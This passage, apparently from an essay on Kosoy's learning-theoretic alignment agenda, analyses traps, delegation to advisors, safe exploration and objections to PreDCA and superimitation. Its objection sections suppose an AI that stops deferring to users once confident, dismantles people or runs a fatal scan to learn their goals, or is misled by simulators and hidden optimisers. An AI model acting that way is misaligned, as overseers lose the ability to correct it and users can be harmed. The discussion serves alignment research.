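Reading the user's program might help here too. In one of Kosoy's optional steps, the AI infers the user's prior as well as their goal. A person's beliefs include what they know about danger, so an AI that recovered those beliefs could learn that a cliff is fatal without watching anyone avoid it. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has proved that an AI could recover a person's beliefs accurately enough for this.

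An AI with the right beliefs would still have to work out what to do. In worlds without traps, efficient algorithms can approach Bayes-optimal behaviour for some simple priors, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that with traps, just approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if there are only a few small, deterministic hypotheses. NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

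To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a machine has 50 switches in a row, and the agent must set each one up or down, in order, without going back. The machine has one of 200 equally likely faults. Each fault has three switches that can clear it, and it clears as soon as the agent sets any one of them correctly. For example, one fault might clear with switch 4 up, switch 17 down or switch 31 up. If the fault clears, the machine runs forever and gives a reward of 1 per round. If the agent reaches the end of the row without clearing it, the machine breaks for good and gives 0.

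Planning is trivial for an agent that knows the fault. An agent that doesn't know it sees only that the fault hasn't cleared yet, so its plan is a list of 50 settings. The best of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible lists is the one that clears the most faults, and finding it is a form of maximum satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem.

If the agent could reset a broken machine, it wouldn't need the calculation. It could set every switch up and, if that failed, every switch down. One of the two passes clears any fault, in about 100 rounds.

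An advisor who knows the fault also makes the calculation unnecessary. If the agent delegates all 50 settings, the machine always runs, because a sane advisor always takes the last chance to clear the fault. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm likewise plans for only one hypothesis at a time and relies on the advisor to keep it out of traps. Removing the advisor therefore takes away a computational shortcut as well as a source of knowledge, though this too is an inference.

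### Planning better without help

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three lines of research on traps, and delegation isn't among them. Two of them concern the calculation.

One approach is to look for approximation algorithms, since a problem that is hard to solve exactly may be easy to solve roughly. In the machine example, a random list leaves each fault uncleared with probability 1/8, and an efficient algorithm can always find a list that clears at least seven eighths of the faults. Complexity theorists have proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share for every problem of this kind, even when some list clears all the faults. An agent with the best possible guarantee might therefore still face a 12.5% risk of breaking the machine when a perfect plan exists. Kosoy hopes for similar results on how well efficient algorithms can do at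 Bayesian planning in general. She also asks whether that problem is harder than the problems in NP, which would make such results much less likely.

The other is to build what Kosoy calls metacognitive agents. Such an agent has an internal computer for running programs, as the user does in Kosoy's model. It forms beliefs about computations the same way it forms beliefs about the weather, and can use what it learns to plan better and improve its own learning.

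The proposal works around traps because running a program is usually harmless. The agent can experiment freely on its internal computer even when experimenting outside it is too dangerous. Before touching the first switch, it could try many search methods on imaginary machines and learn which ones produce good lists. The worst case remains hard, but the problems an agent meets in practice may have a structure that it can learn to exploit.

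Kosoy suggests starting from the theory of learning finite automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states. An algorithm can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and receive a counterexample whenever it guesses wrong. An agent can run a program on inputs it chooses, and in some settings it can also get counterexamples, for instance by predicting the program's outputs and checking them. Whether Bayesian planning can work this way is an open question.

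In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request for her research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, Kosoy lists metacognitive agents as one of the group's three main areas and the navigation of traps as one of the things they could explain. In her later review of the 2023 overview, she called the framework increasingly important but said an in-depth analysis was still pending.

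Neither approach gives the agent knowledge that its prior lacks. If the best list clears 190 of the 200 faults, even an agent with unlimited computing power has a 5% chance of breaking the machine.

### Writing the dangers into the prior

Designers could instead choose the AI's prior so that the AI is neither reckless nor paralysed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions this "prior shaping" in a footnote about how much performance superimitation might lose. The AI would need prior shaping to handle both traps in the world and harmful side effects of the programs it runs, which might exploit a flaw in the hardware.

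Suppose an AI has reason to run 10,000 programs. If its prior gives each of them an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent harm, it estimates about a 0.005% chance of running them all safely, so it will run very few. If its prior puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, it estimates a total risk of 0.1% and runs them freely. But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, running them all will almost certainly do permanent harm. Kosoy hopes that designers can find a prior between these extremes, and argues that this becomes easier the more they harden the computer against such accidents.

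That is plausible for programs, because engineers can test and strengthen the hardware, but it is harder for the world at large. Kosoy introduced delegation because people's knowledge of danger is difficult to write down as a prior, and prior shaping requires someone to write down at least part of it.

### A safe policy in place of an advisor

Kosoy's third line of research on traps, Expanding Safety Envelope, comes closest to delegation. The designers give the agent a policy they know to be safe, or at least one safe action in every state it can reach by safe actions. By following these actions, the agent may discover that others are safe, and taking those may lead to further discoveries. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it can discover to be safe in this way.

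A small grid shows how this differs from having an advisor. Each round, a robot gets the reward shown for its square. It can stay put or move one square up, down or sideways. From a neighbouring square, it can see whether a lit square is solid floor or a hole, but it can't see into a dark square. It knows that exactly one of the two dark squares is a hole and considers each equally likely to be the hole. A robot that falls into a hole gets 0 forever.

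| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Start: 0.2 | Lit floor: 0 | Charging point: 0.6 |
| Centre | Dark: 0 | Lit hole | Dark: 0 |
| Bottom | Lit floor: 0 | Workshop: 1 | Lit floor: 0 |

The safe policy is to stay at the start. From there the robot sees that the top middle square is solid, so it adds that square to the safe set and moves there. It then sees the hole below and the solid floor to its right, and moves to the charging point. The only routes to the workshop cross a dark square, so the safe set stops growing. The robot stays at the charging point and gets 0.6 per round, which is the best any discoverably safe policy can do. Staying there is also Bayes-optimal, because stepping onto a dark square would be worth at most 0.5 per round.

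Suppose the robot has a sane advisor who knows which dark square is solid. The robot delegates, and the advisor eventually steps onto one of the dark squares. A sane advisor never walks into a hole, so that square must be solid. The robot then goes to the workshop and gets 1 per round.

The difference of 0.4 per round comes entirely from the advisor's knowledge. If the solid dark square were lit, the robot could reach the workshop without needing anyone to answer it.

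With a realistic prior, the robot could never be sure that a lit floor would hold. If it required certainty, it would never leave the start. If it accepted a 1 in a million risk for each new square, its total risk over a thousand new squares would be at most 0.1%. Kosoy therefore expects that an agent with a rich prior can only discover actions that are approximately safe, and that proving any kind of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks is likely to be intractable.

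Both methods need someone to supply safe behaviour, but an advisor, unlike a fixed policy written in advance, can respond to situations the designers never considered. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) identify three kinds of assumption that make learning possible where errors might be irreversible: all errors are recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge, or it has external help. They choose the third. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor in situations unlike any it has seen, and it assumes that what is right in one state is probably right in similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero, even with infinitely many states.

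Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers only finitely many states, but her agent can end up doing far better than a mediocre advisor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent does nearly as well as its mentor, and their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of state dimensions increases. With $n$ dimensions, their bound on total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, $T$ has to be $10^{22}$ times larger for the bound on average regret to fall to a tenth of its value.

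### Traps in the work of 2025 and 2026

*Learning Theory*, a list of research questions that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in August 2025, cites Kosoy's overview and asks for an algorithm whose regret stays small even when the environment contains traps and the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. UK AISI lists this among the questions on which it knows of no prior work.

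Taken literally, the request cannot be met for every set of environments, because it fails for any set containing the two worlds with swapped actions. Any answer will have to add an assumption, such as a safe policy or an advisor. Delegation to an advisor is not on the list, but the list does include the related question of whether agents could decline unsafe or uncertain tasks while keeping the total loss to people bounded.

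UK AISI suggests password-guessing games as a test. In Kosoy's version, a wrong password only sends the agent back to the beginning, so the game tests how much an agent has to learn but contains no trap. Locking the agent out after three wrong attempts would add a trap. An agent without a hint would then have about a 3 in a billion chance of guessing a 30-bit password, while an advisor who knew it could type it once.

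The institute also helped fund Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), which deals with efficient computation. Her algorithm predicts the next symbol in a sequence by finding earlier occurrences of the most recent stretch and taking a vote among the symbols that followed them. Each mistake within a repeated stretch eliminates at least half of these occurrences. If a sequence of a million symbols splits into 30 stretches that each copy something earlier, apart from the first appearances of new symbols, the algorithm makes at most about 630 mistakes.

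This is a proved bound for an efficient algorithm, which is rare in the programme. But traps presumably can't arise in this setting, because the predictor takes no actions and a wrong guess doesn't change what comes next. Kosoy plans to extend the work to agents that act for rewards, then to metacognitive agents, and finally to the physicalist framework, so any bearing on traps is several steps away.

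### Putting the advisor back

Kosoy has not published a version of superimitation that includes delegation, so how it might work has to be inferred. One option is to adapt the rule from her 2019 algorithm. Under each hypothesis, a superimitating AI has a program for its user, so it can predict whether the user would ever take a given action. It could take the action itself if the answer is yes under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise hand the decision to the actual user.

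This would probably take away much of the AI's advantage. In the drug example, the chemist would never choose a drug that only the AI's larger search could find, so the rule would treat that choice as possibly fatal and return the decision to the chemist, who can't make it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents the AI's ability to work without people understanding its plans as a strength of superimitation. A designer could apply the rule only to irreversible actions, but the AI needed an advisor because it didn't know which actions are irreversible.

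The actual user's choices also come from someone the AI has already influenced, whereas superimitation is meant to serve the user as they were before that influence. Relying on those choices would again require the assumptions about corruption in Kosoy's delegation theorems. Those theorems also rely on a designated advisor and a true hypothesis, so applying them to a physicalist agent would require new proofs.

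The AI may not need a separate rule for delegating. In the room where it starts, it can ask the user questions, and an AI that maximises expected utility will ask whenever it expects the answer to be worth the delay. In the grid, a robot that believed its user knew the floor would ask which dark square was solid. DIRL's theorem similarly covers a Bayes-optimal agent that has no explicit rule for when to delegate. But the AI would ask only if, under its prior, the user knew things the AI didn't, and if it could calculate what an answer was worth. That calculation can be intractable when there are traps. Kosoy acknowledges that once a PreDCA agent is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility function requires.

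## What objections has precursor detection drawn, and how good are the replies?

An AI that stops deferring once it is confident about its user must first correctly identify who the user is and what they want. Most objections to PreDCA and superimitation concern one of these steps. The rest concern the hypotheses the AI reasons with and the search that produces them. Kosoy and others have answered most of these objections in comment threads. Their replies are mainly arguments, and some rely on theorems that nobody has yet stated precisely.

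### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the joint product of a goal and a planner, which is a person's way of turning goals into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. A gardener with a large harvest may want one and plan well, want a ruined harvest and plan so badly that they always get the opposite, or want nothing and act from reflex.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Reversing both the goal and the planner hardly changes the length of the description, and "the gardener wants to act exactly like this" is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself. An accurate account of the gardener's real goal and mistakes may well be longer than either.

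Kosoy thinks that behaviour can determine a goal, at least for a sufficiently capable agent. Under her agency measure, a goal earns a high score only if the person succeeds at it. Applied to the same gardener as before, it gives these scores:

| Reading of the gardener | Bits needed to do as well | Bits needed to state the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a large harvest and mostly gets it | 400 | 50 | 350 |
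| Wants to act exactly as they do | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0 |
| Wants nothing | about 0 | a few | about 0 |
| Wants a ruined harvest and keeps failing | about 0 | 50 | about −50 |

Kosoy's measure deals with all three odd readings, but only because it assumes that people tend to achieve what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that simplicity alone is not enough and that an observer must also assume something about how people plan. The measure includes such an assumption, so the two positions are closer than they look.

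The assumption causes trouble when people make systematic mistakes. Another researcher's exposition of PreDCA suggests that the preference for simple goals will filter out a person's biases, because a goal that includes them takes longer to state. That works only if the extra length outweighs the better fit to the person's behaviour. Suppose the gardener always overwaters the roses out of habit. Adding "and very wet roses" to the goal might take 10 more bits to state, while matching the gardener at the longer goal might take 30 more bits. The longer goal then scores 370, and the AI considers it about a million times as likely as the plain harvest.

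The 2023 version of the measure could instead explain the wet roses by a false belief that roses need a lot of water. But it can explain behaviour only through goals and beliefs, and a habit may be neither.

### The conjecture that failed

To show that a capable agent's behaviour does determine its goal, Kosoy proposed a uniqueness conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. It concerns AIXI, the ideal agent, with a known prior. If the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$, the conjecture says that they are locally equivalent. This means that around every infinite history $x$ there are numbers $\alpha>0$ and $\beta$ such that

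$$U_1(y)=\alpha\,U_2(y)+\beta$$

for every history $y$ that agrees with $x$ for long enough. Near any given history, the two functions would then differ only in their units and their zero point.

In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R asked two questions about it. The first was whether squaring a utility function between 0 and 1 would leave the best policy unchanged, since squaring preserves the order of outcomes. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, because squaring changes expected values. An agent that prefers a certain 0.6 to an even chance of 0 or 1 would prefer the gamble after squaring, because the certain outcome would be worth 0.36 and the gamble would still be worth 0.5.

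The second question was whether one could slightly change the utility function, far from anything the agent does, without changing the optimal policy. For example, if a strange position in Go were worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy would presumably be the same. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", since one can take $U_2$ to be the same as $U_1$ everywhere except after some action that the optimal policy never takes, and set it to 0 there.

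For example, suppose a perfect agent always opens the left of two doors. Behind the right door is usually a prison and occasionally a garden. $U_1$ gives the two different values, while $U_2$ gives both 0. The left door is best either way, so we can't tell from the agent's policy which function it has. This matters for superimitation because the AI is supposed to do better than the original. An AI that can see the garden behind the right door needs to know how much its user would like it.

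Kosoy listed four possible repairs:

- The utility function could depend only on observations and not on actions.
- It could come from an instrumental reward function. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, this is a reward that the agent doesn't perceive directly but can estimate at any time by some experiment, which may be costly.
- The conjecture could claim equivalence only along histories that the policy can produce. She noted that this might be too weak for superimitation, as the two doors illustrate.
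- The policy could have to be optimal even after actions it would never take. She didn't know how to extend this to agents that are less than perfect.

Another commenter then gave a counterexample to the first repair. Each round, an agent presses one of two buttons and sees a green or a red light. Let $k$ be the number of green lights before the first red one. One utility function is $1-2^{-k}$ and the other is $1-3^{-k}$, and both give 1 if the light is green forever. Neither depends on the actions. The commenter's prior gives probability 3/4 to a world in which the first button always produces green and the second always produces red. Pressing the first button every time is then optimal for both functions.

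But the two functions are not locally equivalent near the all-green history. If the first red light comes after $n$ green ones, the first function falls short of 1 by $2^{-n}$ and the second by $3^{-n}$. The ratio of the shortfalls is $(3/2)^n$, which is 1.5 after one green light and about 58 after ten, so no fixed $\alpha$ works.

The difference affects choices the user never had to make. Suppose the AI can guarantee exactly two green lights or take a gamble with a 40% chance of only one green light and a 60% chance of green forever. Under the first function, the certain option is worth 0.75 and the gamble 0.8. Under the second, they are worth about 0.89 and 0.87. The AI would therefore gamble for a user with the first function but not for a user with the second, even though both users behave identically.

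The commenter pointed out that the counterexample is limited, because always pressing the same button is a very simple policy and so has a low agency score, whereas Kosoy was interested in policies whose score is infinite. The commenter suspected that those policies have the same problem but found it hard to construct a concrete example. Kosoy now notes in the overview that the conjecture is false as stated and that other versions might be true.

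So the programme has a good answer to the claim that every goal fits a person's behaviour equally well, but it has no theorem that a good enough agent's behaviour determines its goal. Real people are far from perfect agents, and Kosoy suspects that their utility functions are somewhat ambiguous. She thinks the AI could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. If the AI chooses arbitrarily, the user loses at most 0.05 in the example with the lights, but could lose the garden in the example with the doors.

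### A powerful planner with a low score

One commenter thinks the measure may also miss some very capable agents. A program that plans by brute force can be short, because it needs only a general planning method, a goal, and a number that sets how long to search, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose the method takes 500 bits, the goal 50 and the number 10. No policy can score much more than the length of its shortest program, so this planner scores at most about 560, however well it plans. The commenter offers this as a heuristic argument.

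If this objection is right, a superhuman planner could score lower on intelligence than an insect with a complicated set of instincts. Superimitation and PreDCA could then both overlook the planner, because superimitation depends on a threshold that excludes insects and PreDCA's classifier uses intelligence as a sign of hostile simulators.

Kosoy replied that she was aware of this, and that a realistic measure would count computing time as well as program length. This is a good reply, because the planner in the argument would need far more computation than any physical machine could perform. But she also said that the realistic version should be based on a prior that is expressive and takes little computation to use, and finding one is an open problem in her programme.

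### Do people have utility functions?

Many people object that humans are inconsistent and have no utility function for an AI to find. Kosoy's main answer is that alignment is a question about what we ought to do. She argues that to call an AI "safe" or "good", or to debate which design to choose, we already have to think of ourselves as agents who have reasonably well-defined values and can choose according to them. She compares this model of people to the centre of mass of the sun. That concept is strictly speaking vague, because it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without difficulty.

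She also finds the evidence from behavioural economics unconvincing. She suspects that much of it doesn't replicate, and argues that people who learn they have an irrational habit usually change it, unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She takes this as a sign that such habits are not part of what people fundamentally want.

Her first argument shows that designers need some model of human values, but not that the right model is a single utility function or that the AI's agent detector would find the model the designers have in mind. The detector has to recover the user's values from the programs running in the user's brain, and whether people are consistent enough for that is partly an empirical question.

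Suppose someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening and switches it off every morning. One could describe them as a single agent with a habit, or as an evening agent and a morning agent who want different things. In the simplest version of superimitation, the AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds more than one user. If it counted two agents here, it would discard the true hypothesis.

Kosoy has considered people who consist of several agents or whose preferences shift over time. She says the framework may need to be extended to cover them, or the problem may resolve itself, because agents who reason alike can coordinate so well that they act as one. She studies the simplest model first and complicates it only after she understands it and sees that it fails. This is a reasonable research method, but it leaves the objection open.

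### Faked and erased evidence

One commenter on the exposition of PreDCA pointed out that the AI can't observe the past directly. It has to infer what the user did before the AI existed from evidence such as photographs or the contents of the user's house. An attacker could destroy or fake this evidence.

The exposition's writer replied that tampering leaves physical traces that a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice. The writer argued that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past is probably too weak to be dangerous, since it is unlikely to fail at this task alone. The commenter still asked whether anyone could bound how much evidence survives, because blowing up many things at once may destroy more than anyone can recover. The writer then agreed that it might be worth considering whether such physical limits make PreDCA slightly more dangerous for very capable systems.

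The commenter is right about erasure, because intelligence can't recover lost information. If a fire destroys the only letters in which the user said whether to keep or sell the family farm, even a perfect reasoner has to fall back on its prior. But the protocol offers some protection, because the user is present. The AI can watch them and ask questions, and what they do now is evidence about what they wanted before.

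Faking seems the more serious threat. PreDCA has no reward channel to corrupt, but the AI still learns about its user through its sensors and the historical record, and people can tamper with both. An attacker may not need to fake anything, because the protocol selects the person in the tightest causal loop with the AI. An intruder who takes the user's place before the AI starts therefore counts as the user. Better inference or more intelligence would not correct this, so the designers would have to prevent it with physical security.

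### Would the AI gain by dismantling people?

A more drastic worry is that the AI might take people apart and build something easier to please. Kosoy called this kind of problem tricky but probably tractable. Her answer is the same cut-off that keeps the AI from drugging its user. The AI serves programs that the universe was already running before anyone switched it on, so dismantling people afterwards doesn't change which programs it serves.

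The reply removes one incentive, but others may remain. An AI could still dismantle people for material or to learn more about them, and only the user's inferred goal would stop it.

Suppose the AI is 90% sure which of two plans its user wants, and the right plan is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Without further information, it expects a value of 0.9. If a fatal brain scan would settle the question, the AI would perform the scan unless the user's goal counted their death as a loss of more than 0.1. Most people would count it as a far greater loss, and a capable AI would presumably have gentler ways to find out. Still, the user's safety depends entirely on whether the AI has inferred their goal correctly. Kosoy's framework defines what it means for a program to run or to be an agent, but she says these definitions come with caveats and may hold only approximately.

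### Simulators who fool the AI but not the user

One commenter called the worry about acausal attacks pointless, because no safety proposal could survive if we really lived in a hostile simulation. The reply was that the attack can work even if we don't live in one, as long as the AI's preference for simple hypotheses leads it to believe that we do. Designers can't just tell the AI that it isn't in a simulation, because they would have to specify formally what counts as one.

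Kosoy's defence that doesn't use a classifier is her physicalist agreement conjecture, that two physicalist agents in the same universe with similar priors and evidence end up with similar beliefs. It resembles Robert Aumann's theorem that two people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event.

Two Cartesian agents can assign very different probabilities to the same hypothesis. Suppose a simulation hypothesis takes 20 fewer bits to state than the truth from the AI's viewpoint, but 10 more bits from the user's. The AI then considers the simulation about a million times as likely as the truth, while the user considers it about a thousandth as likely. This difference should disappear between physicalist agents, which have no privileged viewpoint.

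The conjecture is still informal, partly because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no rule for updating beliefs. An agent's "beliefs after seeing the evidence" therefore have no general definition, and Kosoy can describe them only in terms of the agent's behaviour. Nobody has also specified how similar the priors must be, or how closely the two agents must observe each other.

Kosoy also raised the possibility that the agents need similar utility functions. This would make the argument circular, because the AI gets its utility function from the user it finds in its hypotheses, and the theorem would guarantee that it finds the right goal only if it already had that goal. Kosoy conceded that the result might then be "a useless tautology". She hoped to avoid the circularity in a way similar to how Löb's theorem, a result in logic, avoids it for certain programs that play the prisoner's dilemma.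 Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and both can find such proofs even though the proofs seem to depend on each other. The version of the conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doesn't include the condition about utility functions.

The conjecture is the most important unproved claim in the protocol. Without it, superimitation's only filter against simulators is a rule that discards hypotheses with no user or more than one, and a careful simulator could get past that rule. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only agreement, which does not ensure truth.

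### Optimisers hidden in the search

Kosoy originally argued that hostile optimisers can enter a PreDCA agent only through its hypotheses. Such an agent learns a model of the world and then computes the best policy for that model. Because the second step involves no learning, she suspected that it couldn't produce a new agent with goals of its own. She added that the distinction between the two steps is less clear in modern systems that also learn their policies, and that these systems' learned value estimates should count as part of the hypothesis.

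A commenter on her note thought this overlooks the process that updates the hypotheses. A brute-force search is too simple to hide anything, but a practical AI would use elaborate shortcuts. Suppose it improves its search by keeping the rules whose suggestions fit the evidence best. One rule might survive by suggesting hypotheses that fit all the evidence so far but describe the user slightly wrongly, in a way that matters for later decisions. No hypothesis would then contain a hostile agent, so filtering hypotheses wouldn't help.

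Kosoy gave three replies:

1. The AI won't use open-ended shortcuts. It will run an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, as some existing algorithms do in simpler settings.
2. For computations that hack the computer they run on, she relies on prior shaping and secure hardware.
3. She hopes that an agreement theorem will rule out every undesirable hypothesis, with its exact assumptions left for future work.

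The commenter accepted this and said that the role of mathematical guarantees had been the main misunderstanding.

Others also raised this point in comments on the exposition. Its writer had argued that an AI using approximations would make random errors, which are unlikely to add up to a consistent hostile goal. A commenter replied that the errors needn't be random, because whatever survives a selection process has in effect been optimised to survive. The writer agreed, and suggested that PreDCA may only have moved the difficulty from a vast space of possible AI designs to a vast space of possible search methods. The commenter concluded that the protocol solves this part of alignment by assuming that "we will later have an ideal learning theory with provable guarantees".

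That description is fair, although Kosoy presents the theory as something her programme still has to deliver. Her examples of algorithms that converge are support vector machines, a classic method for classifying data, and learners for small Markov decision processes. Both are far simpler than an AI that models the whole world, including its user.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also allows the final system to be only loosely based on the formal model, as long as its builders can argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. The objection is strongest for such a system, because the guarantee might not hold for an algorithm that only resembles the one in the proof.

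### The weaknesses Kosoy lists

When Kosoy first described PreDCA, she named three main concerns about it. The first was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes, which only more mathematical work on physicalist agents could rule out. Her later definition, which applies the bridge transform twice, is an attempt at such work. The second was the classifier. The 2023 version removes it but relies more heavily on the agreement conjecture.

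The third was what she called inherent "incorrigibility", the AI's limited deference to its users once it is confident about who they are. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is so poorly specified that even a complete theory of alignment might do away with the concept instead of showing how to achieve it. She adds that powerful tools for understanding what the AI is thinking would reduce the concern, and that finding out how to provide them is worthwhile.

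This third weakness makes the others worse, because people would normally catch a mistake about the user or their goal by watching the AI and correcting it. Suppose the AI wrongly concludes that the gardener wants very wet roses. The gardener can protest, but under superimitation the protest is at most indirect evidence of what they wanted before the AI began to influence them.
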